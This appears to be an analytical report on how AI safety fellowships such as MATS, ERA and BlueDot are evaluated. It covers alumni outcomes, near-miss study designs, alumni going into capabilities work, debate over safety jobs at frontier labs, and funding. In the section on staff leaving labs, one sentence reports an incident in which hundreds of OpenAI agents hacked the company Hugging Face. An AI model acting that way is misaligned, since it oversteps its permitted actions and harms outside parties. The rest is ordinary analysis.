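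MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. When alumni explained how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS's written summary ranks skills below connections and résumés, but its own table ranks them above both. Together, résumés, connections and references received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills. These three benefits help employers notice and trust an applicant. If MATS mainly helps in this way, some of its alumni's success may come at the expense of equally capable applicants without such a reference.

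Christopher Clay avoided the problem of missing replies by looking up 647 current and former fellows of nine programs. He found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The table covers the five programs with the most profiles.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
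| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

ERA appears to lead to other fellowships more often than MATS does. In policy, 13 people had moved directly between GovAI and ERA. The figures for later fellowships are probably too low because some people in the dataset were still in a fellowship.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows went on to another program. A commenter replied that if a fellowship is a way of paying for a career change, some people will need three months and others six. Who is right depends on whether the second fellowship teaches something new or only supports people who can't find a job, which the profiles don't show.

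Clay also estimated that about 80% of fellows stayed in AI safety. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgment of what counted as safety work, and called it directional. It agrees with the MATS figures, but a third of his profiles are of MATS alumni, so it is a weak independent check.

### What 17 programs have published

In 2026, an evaluation specialist audited 17 programs. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. The audit covered most of the programs people in the field would name, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot, Astra, Horizon and the Anthropic fellowship. The auditor used AI to find the programs' claims about their results, then checked every figure against the original page.

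| What the auditor looked for | Programs that had published it |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial | 0 of 17 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 of 17 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| The response rate of the survey behind a claim | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats alongside the main figure | 2 of 17 |

Programs that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own opinions. The auditor noticed that the most impressive figures appeared in the least careful documents. For example, LASR Labs claims only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS and ARENA publish proper reports with more modest figures.

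These programs are small and young, and few employ anyone trained in evaluation, so it is understandable that they haven't run a randomized trial. They have little excuse for omitting response rates, which take one line to report. ML4Good said the audit had encouraged it to publish its own assessment.

### Would the person have entered, and would someone else have taken the job?

The auditor argues that when a graduate gets a safety job, the field gains a researcher only if the graduate would not have found such work without the program and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead.

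Suppose 100 graduates of a program take safety jobs, and 50 of them would have done so anyway. If employers could have filled 30 of the other 50 jobs just as well, the program has added 20 people to the field:

people added = placements × share who would not have entered × share of those jobs nobody else could have filled as well

A placement rate doesn't measure how many people a program adds to AI safety, because it includes graduates who would have entered the field anyway. A program that places a fifth of its graduates could add more people than one that places every graduate, if all of the second program's graduates would have found such jobs without it.

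Almost all discussion of the programs' effects is about whether graduates would have entered the field anyway, perhaps because programs can ask their own alumni. Only employers can say whom they would have hired instead. Of the organizations the auditor looked at, only 80,000 Hours had come close to asking them. It counted 15 cases in which it suggested someone an employer was not otherwise considering and the employer hired them. Programs could collect better data by asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if the graduate had not applied and who the other finalists were.

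The calculation leaves out some benefits. One commenter pointed out that programs save employers time by testing people first, and the auditor agreed that this has value even if every graduate would have entered the field anyway. Programs may also help people reach more useful jobs or start work sooner. Founders are a special case because a new organization creates jobs that would not otherwise exist.

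### How a near-miss comparison works

A near-miss comparison looks at the later careers of applicants who only just got into a program and those who were narrowly rejected. Since the two groups had similar applications, a large difference between their careers is probably due to the program.

The groups will still differ slightly. If applicants just above the cutoff average 7.2 and those just below it average 6.8, and each extra point is associated with a 10-percentage-point higher chance of a safety job, the admitted group would be 4 percentage points more likely to get a safety job even if the program did nothing. A regression discontinuity design corrects for this. The researcher plots later success against application score, fits one line to the admitted applicants and another to the rejected ones, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

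Some applicants above the cutoff turn down their offers, and some below it get in from a waiting list. A "fuzzy" version of the design allows for them:

effect of attending = jump in success at the cutoff ÷ jump in attendance at the cutoff

If 80% of people just above the cutoff attend and 20% of those just below it do, attendance jumps by 60 percentage points at the cutoff. A 12-point jump in the share with safety jobs would then mean that attending raised a person's chance of having one by 20 points.

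The auditor proposes to measure whether applicants work full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. Researchers could collect both from public profiles and conference proceedings, without a survey. They would need applicants' consent or a documented legal justification, because people submitted their applications for a different purpose. The auditor also wants the programs to publish their definitions and planned analysis in advance, because otherwise a program could run the study privately and release only a flattering result.

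MATS would have to adapt the method because its streams rank applicants separately, and mentors may score by different standards. However, it has an obvious comparison group in the 63 people who appeared in at least one stream's ranking in summer 2026 but received no offer.

Many applicants whom MATS rejects will attend another program, and a study of MATS alone would count them as untrained. It would therefore measure what MATS adds when other fellowships are available, which may be very little even if fellowships as a whole have a large effect. A joint study could compare people who attended any program with those who attended none, although applicants whom every program rejects are probably weaker.

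### How many people a study needs

A single cohort is too small for this kind of study. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the smallest difference that a study can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share who would enter the field anyway and *n* is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 comes from two common standards. The study should detect a real difference four times out of five, and it should report a difference that does not exist no more than one time in 20.

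If half of the applicants would get safety jobs anyway and each group has 60 people, the program would have to raise that share by about 25 percentage points, to 75%, for a study to be likely to detect the effect. With 600 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 8 points, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp turned 5% to 10% of its participants into researchers. A study would need about 390 people in each group to detect an effect of 10 percentage points, and almost 1,600 in each group to detect an effect of 5. A regression discontinuity design would need even more, because it has to estimate the slope on each side of the cutoff as well as the gap at the cutoff.

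No single fellowship has that many people near its cutoff, so the auditor suggests that programs pool their data. If 15 programs each contributed 20 people from each side of the cutoff in two application rounds, for 40 per side, the study would have 600 people in each group. The average effect across all 15 programs would help a funder decide whether to support more fellowships, but it would not identify the best one.

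Small studies can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. If a study with 60 people in each group found that admitted applicants were 10 percentage points more likely to have a safety job, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −8 to 28 points. That result would not show whether the program had succeeded or failed, but it would cast doubt on a claim that the program had raised the share by 40 points.

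### Kidd's replies

In response to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to admit only people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. It deliberately selects the strongest applicants, and he argued that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option.

The auditor replied that speed is easier to study, because researchers can measure how long both admitted and rejected applicants take to find their first safety job. But the study would still need many people. If the time to a first job typically varied by 12 months from person to person, a study with 60 people in each group could reliably detect only a difference of about six months. It would also have to account for people who never found a safety job, since leaving them out would make a program that discouraged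 people from entering the field look fast.

A commenter with experience in global health suggested that, for one round, MATS choose fellows at random from among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who want to work only with the strongest people, and that MATS cannot make them accept a fellow they did not choose. He also thought that a worse cohort could do real damage if advanced AI is only a few years away. He added that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

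These are good reasons not to assign fellows to mentors at random, but they do not apply to a study of past applicants. The auditor made this point and added that a shortage of time strengthens the case for using data that programs already have. MATS could look up its summer 2024 applicants today without changing anything for current mentors. It could also draw lots when a mentor considers two people equally good for one place.

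Kidd also replied that funders already know more than the public does. He said Coefficient Giving had reviewed MATS in detail several times but never published the reviews, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He thought its staff might judge AI safety programs better than an outside evaluator who did not understand the research. Counting jobs and papers can be misleading because even experts disagree about whether some well-known safety methods have made AI safer.

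That is a fair criticism of simple measures. But a funder choosing the best available grant may not need to know how much a program causes, and may never compare its graduates with the people it rejected. Applicants and smaller donors cannot learn from reviews they have not seen. Kidd agreed that a review by a capable independent team would be better than one by the funder. He said he would fund an independent evaluator for the field himself if it were not an obvious conflict of interest.

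### The argument about a few exceptional fellows

Someone who has worked with ML4Good raised a different objection. In their experience, three of the 15 people in a typical group often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and the program exists mostly for those three. A near-miss comparison covers only people near the admission cutoff, so it could show no effect even if the program greatly helped its best participants.

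The auditor answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the program, so the program may have the largest effect on people near the cutoff, even if each of them achieves less than the top applicants. The auditor accepted that the method can help a funder decide whether a program should take 70 people instead of 60, but is less suited to deciding whether the program should exist.

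Neither of them has data on this, and the calculation could support either side. Suppose one fellow's career is worth 100 ordinary ones. Improving that career by 1% then achieves as much as bringing one ordinary researcher into the field. An exceptional person could easily gain that much by starting a few months earlier or meeting the right co-founder.

The argument also depends on whether programs can recognize exceptional people in advance. The ML4Good commenter had never seen someone from the bottom tenth of those admitted end up in the top tenth. But the senior researcher who rated 60 junior people found that one of the two who later seemed most promising had first seemed below average. If selection is that unreliable, some exceptional people are near the cutoff, and a large enough study would include a few of them. Programs could also study their most successful alumni individually,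 asking them, their colleagues and their employers what the program had changed.

### What studies of research grants found

Researchers have used these methods for years to study grants for young scientists. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch scientists who narrowly won an early-career grant of €250,000 with those who narrowly missed one. Later, 26% of the winners and 10% of the others won a mid-career grant. Winners had a 28% chance of becoming a full professor, compared with 19% for the others. But winning did not measurably increase their publications or citations.

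Part of the difference arose because only 40% of the people who missed the first grant applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. On these figures, the difference in applications accounts for roughly 30% to 50% of the gap in mid-career grants, depending on the method of calculation. Winners who applied also succeeded more often, perhaps because the first grant impressed reviewers.

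A prestigious award can improve someone's career without improving their research, so judging a fellowship by the jobs or grants its alumni get can be misleading. The comparison with the Dutch grant is inexact, because the grant gave money to people who already had a PhD, while a fellowship usually provides a mentor and several months of training. The finding about rejection probably applies more closely to fellowships. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost fellowships almost nothing and might keep some good people from giving up.

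A larger study found a much smaller effect. According to FNR, Luxembourg's national research fund, a team led by Vincent Traag of Leiden University combined more than 109,000 applications to six funders. Among all applicants, 26% of those who received early funding later won more funding, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a gap small enough to be partly due to chance. Most of the 11-point gap among all applicants therefore came from existing differences between the people who won and those who did not. A fellowship that compared its alumni with everyone it had rejected could exaggerate its effect just as much.

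American data seemed to show that rejection could even help. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who had applied for a major National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant. Narrowly missing the grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. But those who stayed did better than the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners'.

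One explanation is that rejection drove out weaker scientists. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group was still ahead, so they concluded that failure had probably made some scientists better. Traag's team found the same pattern among people who applied again, but no difference when it included everyone who narrowly won or lost. The team suspects that rejected scientists reapply mainly when their work is going well, which would make the ones who reapply look better than the winners.

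A study could make a useful AI safety program look ineffective if it compared fellows only with rejected applicants who were still in the field two years later, since those applicants are probably unusually determined or talented. To avoid this, the study needs to follow everyone who applied, including people who have gone back to their old jobs.

Effects can also differ between groups. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports that winners of British awards later raised more research income but had no other advantage overall. But women who won gained more citations and influence in their field than women who did not. The average effect of an AI safety fellowship could similarly hide a benefit to one group, such as people who arrived with no contacts in the field.

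### What a startup program found about mentoring

Start-Up Chile, a government program for new companies, resembles a fellowship more than a research grant does. It selected about 100 startups at a time and gave each one about $40,000 and a shared office for six months. About 20 in each group also won places in a "school". Those in the school met program staff, other founders and industry experts every month, set goals and had to account for their progress. They also represented the program at public events and met its prominent guests.

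Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, compared startups on either side of both cutoffs. They found no evidence that money and an office alone improved a company's growth, fundraising or survival. With the school added, companies raised about three times as much money and employed twice as many people (an average of 1.8 instead of 0.9). The school data covered only 59 startups that attended and 217 that competed for a place and lost.

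The result gives some support to programs that spend heavily on mentors and research managers, and some reason to question what residencies achieve if they offer little more than office space and peers. But AI safety residencies often take people who already know how to do their work, while Start-Up Chile took beginners. The school also gave its startups publicity, and investors may have treated admission to it as a mark of quality. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee could not separate these effects from the effect of what the founders learned, and a study of MATS would have the same problem.

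Their method would work well for AI safety programs. They looked up results online for all 3,258 applicants, including the 2,642 who did not take part, and checked their findings with two surveys. This should be easier in AI safety, a small field in which many people have public profiles.

### What employers want

A fellowship can add people to the field only if organizations can take them on. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that organizations had too few senior researchers to supervise new staff. Even organizations with money therefore could not hire many beginners, and they wanted people who could work almost independently from the start. The interviews were not a quantitative survey and included few people from policy. MATS also stands to benefit from the conclusion that fellowships are crucial for hiring.

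The number of people a program adds to the field depends more on how many participants it trains to work independently than on how many it trains overall. Extra trainees who fall just short of what employers need will mostly compete with one another for the same few places, but helping someone reach that level may let an employer fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Employers told MATS that they gave more weight to the opinion of a researcher they knew than to a degree, an interview or even a paper. Some found three-month fellowships too short to tell who could work independently and who did well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Employers also suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow. This would take little effort and might help fellows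 whose mentors are less well known, provided mentors were willing to include criticism.

Some jobs are out of reach for most fellows, even strong ones. An example is building safety methods into products at the largest AI companies, which engineers must do without making the model worse at other tasks. The companies usually fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems, and outsiders cannot easily practice the work.

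AI agents are changing what employers need from juniors. Some teams at these companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as agents began to build entire features. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents because they noticed badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and someone had to rewrite later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems.

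More than half of the technical organizations also expected Connectors, who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. At the time of the interviews, however, employers mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda, so a fellow who had trained as a Connector could have had trouble finding a job then.

The interviews are now a year old and record what employers expected, not how many juniors they later hired. Program growth doesn't settle the question either, since larger cohorts show only that more people want to enter the field and that someone will pay to train them. The auditor has suggested collecting data on how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail. If employers also recorded the level of each job, the data would show whether junior posts are disappearing or just harder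 to get.

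## Alumni in capabilities work and the net effect

Some people who train for AI safety end up in capabilities work. If a program caused this, the harm counts against the good the program does, and some critics think the harm could be greater than the good.

The most common worry is that someone who has learned to train and test language models can do so for any AI company. In 2023, MATS listed criticisms of programs like its own, including that they speed up AI progress "by encouraging talent that ends up furthering capabilities". MATS agreed that this concern was real.

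Other critics object even to safety jobs at frontier labs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has asked safety-minded staff to leave these companies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum have disputed the main argument for staying.

Effective altruists founded many of the training programs and make up many of their participants. Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticizes the movement more broadly, calling effective altruists a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies. On this view, the movement helped create the AI race that its programs train people to make safer.

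### How many alumni work on capabilities

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS found that one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was "working/interning on AI capabilities". It had first reported five people (7%), but two of them had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and another two had replied too late. Counting those two late replies gives 3 of 74 (4.1%), but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late replies.

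Respondents could choose more than one description of their work. Most people on safety teams at the large AI companies chose "alignment/control", but some also chose capabilities, so the three respondents who chose capabilities may include people with safety jobs. However, more than half of eligible alumni did not reply, and those who had left the field had less reason to. If a tenth of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the share among all eligible alumni would be about 6%.

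Christopher Clay estimated that about 30 of the 647 fellows he looked up (4.5%) worked at frontier labs but not on their safety teams. This count could include a lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI, and it leaves out engineers building models at smaller companies.

Someone defending MATS used the 2024 survey to calculate that its alumni held about three capabilities jobs for every 100 safety jobs. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its data on alumni careers showed a less favorable ratio of one capabilities job for every eight safety jobs, or 12.5 per 100.

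| Source | What counts as capabilities work | Result | Safety jobs per capabilities job |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | Whatever respondents described that way | 1 of 72 | 35 |
| The same, with two late replies | The same | 3 of 74 | About 12 |
| Clay's profiles, nine programs | Any job at a frontier lab outside its safety teams | About 30 of 647 | About 18, using his estimate that 80% stayed in AI safety |
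| Kidd's comment on MATS alumni | Not defined | Ratio only | 8 |

Kidd's ratio is probably the best guide for MATS, because it comes from career data and he has no reason to make the program look worse. But he did not say how many people it covers or how MATS classified their jobs. MATS also seems to have been too optimistic in 2023, when it thought it "very unlikely" that it produced even one to five capabilities researchers per cohort. If 50% to 80% of a 60-person cohort take safety jobs, Kidd's ratio of eight to one implies that about four to six people go into capabilities.

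### Which jobs count

Many jobs at AI companies are hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. In post-training, a company takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and solve long problems, which can make it both safer and more useful. Engineers can also use the results of an evaluation for dangerous abilities to decide what to improve next.

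Research done for safety can later help advance capabilities. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026) mentions that Tomek Korbak wrote his PhD on using reinforcement learning to align language models when GPT-2 was new, then applied those techniques at Anthropic. Companies now use reinforcement learning to make models much more capable as well as better behaved.

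Suppose that 80 alumni have safety jobs and 10 have capabilities jobs, a ratio of 8 to 1. If 10 of the 80 work in post-training or evaluations and a stricter classifier counts those jobs as capabilities work, the ratio falls to 3.5 to 1. If five of the 10 capabilities jobs are in post-training and a more generous classifier counts them as safety work, the ratio rises to 17 to 1. Differences in classification can therefore change the ratio for the same 90 people by a factor of nearly five.

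Some people would draw the line between safety and capabilities work very differently. One commenter on the programs' effects worried that some research makes today's models reliable without helping anyone control much smarter ones, and so could mainly help companies release models sooner. The commenter did not accept the most extreme version of this argument, but anyone who does would count a large part of what MATS fellows do as capabilities work.

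Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the field's resources go toward building AI that speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. A model that can do one kind of research can presumably do much of the other. Whether this strategy makes AI safer depends on the difference between the two effects, which nobody can determine from an alumnus's job title.

### The break-even point

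At eight to one, a program does net harm only if one capabilities hire does more than eight times as much harm as one safety hire does good. That assumes the program caused every hire, or at least the same share of each kind. More generally, the harm from one capabilities hire has to exceed

(*S* × *a*) / (*C* × *b*)

times the good from one safety hire. Here *S* and *C* are the numbers of safety and capabilities hires, *a* is the share of safety hires that would not have happened without the program, and *b* is the same share for capabilities hires.

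| Safety hires the program caused | Capabilities hires the program caused | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 8 |
| Half | Half | 8 |
| A quarter | All | 2 |
| A tenth | All | 0.8 |
| All | A quarter | 32 |

The result is most worrying if a program admits people who were already going to work on safety but gives the rest a way into capabilities work. If the program caused only a tenth of its safety hires but all of its capabilities hires, it would do net harm even if a capabilities hire did slightly less harm than a safety hire did good. If it caused all of its safety hires and a quarter of its capabilities hires, it would do net harm only if a capabilities hire did more than 32 times as much harm as a safety hire did good.

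Even 32 may be too low for a program that draws people away from capabilities work. If 20 of the 90 alumni would have gone into capabilities without the program and only 10 did, it reduced the number of capabilities workers, so the 10 who did are not evidence of harm. MATS made a similar argument in 2023. Its median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and it believed that most participants would have worked in AI anyway.

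The net effect also depends on where alumni would otherwise have worked. MATS also argued that most capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation". If so, a program could speed up dangerous research by moving someone from an image-generation company to a frontier lab. Some people would not have worked in AI at all. Neel Nanda, for example, nearly took a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street before he tried AI safety internships, according to Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). He went into interpretability, but if someone like him had gone into capabilities, the programs that drew that person into AI would have been responsible.

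Kidd thinks the programs are nowhere near the break-even point. In 2023, MATS estimated that one more of its participants working on safety would offset five to ten more capabilities researchers. In the comment that gave the eight-to-one ratio, Kidd raised this to about 100, though he thought 10 "isn't crazy". A program with eight times as many safety hires as capabilities hires would do 800 times as much good as harm if the figure is 100, and 80 times as much if it is 10.

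These weights are guesses by someone who runs a program, and they describe the median capabilities researcher. MATS alumni are unlikely to be typical, because MATS rejects about 19 of every 20 applicants and the best capabilities jobs are at the leading companies. At the more cautious weight of 10, one capabilities hire would need to do as much harm as 80 median researchers to cancel the good done by eight safety hires. If the program caused only a tenth of its safety hires but all of its capabilities hires, the threshold falls to eight median researchers. It is easier to imagine a very strong engineer at a frontier lab doing that much harm.

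A commenter offered a simpler defense with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, adding 500 to each group improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But by the same reasoning, adding 500 capabilities researchers and only 51 safety researchers would also be an improvement. The ratio is a poor measure if the main danger is that AI arrives before anyone knows how to control it, because then the extra 500 capabilities researchers do harm by shortening the time available.

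### Other recruits and screening for motivation

A common reply is that frontier labs can hire plenty of other people. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) notes that an influential 2022 memo warned against building a mass movement in AI safety, and that the frontier companies still grew two- to threefold a year. This suggests that the safety field's caution did little to slow them, but it doesn't show that every hire was replaceable, since a company growing that fast may struggle to find enough top researchers. If the next-best candidate would have done the job 90% as well, hiring an alumnus adds only a tenth of that person's work to the company's progress.

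The same argument weakens the case for placing alumni on the labs' safety teams. Programs cannot fairly assume that capabilities hires are replaceable and safety hires are not without evidence that safety jobs are harder to fill.

Programs such as ARENA and MATS also screen for motivation. MATS said in 2023 that it advertised mainly in AI safety circles, asked difficult questions about AI risk and paid much less than industry internships. One commenter thought such measures did more harm than good, because by then everyone knew that AI offered money and status. MATS agreed that it was unlikely to add to the hype, but kept the screening because the program's access to scientists at leading companies could attract people who mainly wanted a career in AI.

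Low pay is a weaker filter now that Anthropic pays its fellows so well. Low pay also selects partly for people who can afford to earn less. Screening for concern about AI does not necessarily keep people out of capabilities work, because some very worried people think the best plan is for a careful company to build powerful AI first.

### Whether to take a safety job at a frontier lab

That idea is central to a dispute that intensified in autumn 2026. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Bengio addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.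 He also rejected each company's belief that it alone would use the technology responsibly. He invited readers to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He therefore has an interest in recruiting them, though he can also offer a place to people who leave.

Scott Alexander, a writer popular in the AI safety community, published the best-known answer, *Against SURA* (2026), at the end of the month. He opposes what he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that worried employees and companies should stop whatever their competitors do. He would prefer a global pause, but if none comes, he thinks the companies that take alignment seriously should build up a lead and then stop together for as long as it lasts. They would spend those months using very advanced AI to work on alignment, and release their system just before a less careful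 competitor caught up. Without good alignment teams, they would waste that time.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a pause will probably not happen and that many good outcomes depend on the backup plan. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. But he is unsure whether a few more resignations would hurt the backup plan, and on balance expects a reasonable number would help it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that the plan "functionally" amounts to racing, and that any company or country can persuade itself that it is the good one and should therefore be in front.

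Buterin's objection is strong against using the plan to justify capabilities work, but weaker against working only on alignment, because alignment research could still be useful if the company lost its lead or agreed to a pause. Bengio's argument has a similar gap, since safety research can make a model less dangerous without slowing anyone down. But Alexander's plan works only if the company's safety staff can tell its leaders when it is time to stop, and the leaders then do so.

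Recent events give some reason to doubt the second condition. In October, Korbak and two colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies after the company fired them. They said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The letter gives only their side. If it is accurate, it shows why outsiders need informed people inside a company and how easily the company can remove those people.

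Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes colleagues who felt trapped because less careful people would take their place if they stopped, but continuing might mean taking part in enormous harm. Benton left for METR because he thinks governments will not restrain AI development unless the public can see what the companies are doing.

Leaving can also draw attention to the danger. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9 over the risk of human extinction, and *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a surge of public interest in the following days. Company chief executives were also calling for a slowdown at the time, so the surge cannot be attributed to Coxon alone, and later resignations may attract less notice.

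Most of this debate is about experienced staff and applies differently to someone who has just finished a fellowship. A newcomer who turns down a job at Anthropic gets no press coverage and has no inside knowledge to share. Benton, Korbak, Wang and Balesni could inform outsiders partly because they had worked inside. But a newcomer who takes the job also adds less to the alignment teams that Alexander's plan needs, and may find it harder to disagree with an employer.

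This dispute can change the break-even ratio more than any doubt about who works on capabilities. If 30 of the 80 safety hires are at frontier labs, which is plausible given that Anthropic alone has hired over a third of its past fellows, and those 30 do neither good nor harm, the ratio falls from 8 to 5. If each does as much harm as a capabilities hire, it falls to 1.25. Someone who fully accepted Alexander's plan might count some capabilities work at a careful company as good, which would leave the calculation without a clear harm to weigh.

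### Did the movement create the labs?

Bensinger's charge is the hardest to express as a ratio, because a handful of founders can outweigh hundreds of ordinary hires. In the example, the program produces 80 safety hires and 10 capabilities hires. Even if nine of those 10 each did only as much harm as a safety hire does good, the program would do net harm if the tenth did more than 71 times that much, as the founder of a leading AI company might.

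Bensinger usually doubts that any one person worsened the race much, since someone else might have done the same. He finds this excuse less convincing for effective altruists because their combination of traits and views was so unusual. Alexander replied that MIRI, where Bensinger works, had itself introduced DeepMind to its funders and helped interest Sam Altman and Elon Musk in AI. He also argued that without safety-minded people in the companies, the firms now racing would be doing hardly any alignment research. The world might have gained a couple of years, but he thinks people would have recognized the danger about that much later.

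Oliver Habryka of Lightcone thinks that if the movement's efforts to recruit and train people are blamed for the labs, it is plausible, but not obvious, that those efforts have done more harm than good. He argued that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must also count the benefits, including a community that had studied the problem for years before most people noticed it. Bergal, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds many of the training programs, admits that such work can empower people who make things worse. She still judges the overall effect very positive, but mostly leaves the arguments against this view for private discussion.

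Training programs deserve only limited blame for this, given when the companies were founded. DeepMind was founded in 2010, before any of the programs existed. OpenAI followed in December 2015, five months after the first MIRI summer program, and Anthropic in 2021, before the first MATS cohort. Their founding is therefore better evidence about the movement's ideas, donors and personal networks than about fellowships. But it does show that people who are sincerely concerned about AI may still start a company that joins the race, which matters now that several programs are trying to produce founders.

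### What programs can do about it

Most programs rely on screening, which happens before anyone knows what job a fellow will take. The Future of Life Institute's pledge for its technical PhD fellows goes further by discouraging safety jobs at certain AI companies as well as capabilities jobs. It therefore suits a funder who agrees with Bengio much better than one who agrees with Alexander.

Career advice could be more selective. Habryka suggests asking whether a program sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward them for helping others understand the situation. Fellows could ask the same about a particular team, though they should probably not rely only on a mentor who works for the team's company. MATS has many such mentors and could arrange for fellows to hear from former employees.

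Better tracking would help readers assess every version of the criticism. A program could publish how many alumni work at each frontier lab and on what kind of team, listing post-training and evaluations separately so that readers can apply their own definitions of capabilities work. In 2024, MATS said it was researching where each of its alumni worked and would share the results separately. Kidd's ratio is useful, but it does not provide this breakdown.

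Comparing participants with narrowly rejected applicants could then show whether a program makes people more or less likely to go into capabilities work. Programs would have to pool their data for this too. If 5% of rejected applicants went into capabilities, even a study with 600 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 percentage points or more.

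## Who pays and what each new researcher costs

Most AI safety training programs are free, and many pay participants. The money comes mainly from philanthropic funders, especially Coefficient Giving, and from companies that run their own fellowships.

### The funders

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025. About $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving or from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which pays for many of the grants that Coefficient recommends. In 2024, the total was $6.2 million, with about 65% from Coefficient and another 24% from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The Initiative had handled MATS's money before MATS became an independent charity and may have been passing on earlier grants.

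The $50 million that Kairos received in 2026 also came from Coefficient and covers two years. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* announced an earlier grant of $886,285. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, has 12 now and wants 18 by the end of the year.

BlueDot Impact had raised $35 million at an earlier count. About 87% of that came from two grants, one of roughly $5 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (*BlueDot Impact General Support 2024*) and one of $25.6 million over three years from Good Ventures. BlueDot Impact now gives its total as $71 million but does not name the donors behind the increase. It has given out $12.6 million in grants.

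The table lists some large recent grants and a few smaller ones for comparison. The dates for BlueDot, PIBBSS and ML4Good come from Good Ventures' grants list.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos | 2026 | $50 million | Two years of growth and new programs |
| BlueDot Impact | June 2025 | $25.6 million | General support for three years |
| MATS | May to September 2025 | $20.0 million in four payments | Not stated |
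| PIBBSS | April 2025 | $1.7 million | Summer fellowship |
| ARENA | January 2025 | About $1.0 million | Bootcamps |
| ML4Good | June 2025 | $0.95 million | Bootcamps |

Other donors' AI safety funding is growing faster than Coefficient Giving's. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest that describes many of its numbers as best guesses, projects that Longview Philanthropy's funding will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's from nothing to $250 million. By the digest's figures, Coefficient's share of the total falls from almost three-quarters to a little over half. The true share may be lower, because the digest counts $1 billion from Coefficient in 2026 as AI safety funding, while Coefficient's own $1 billion figure covers both AI safety and biological risks.

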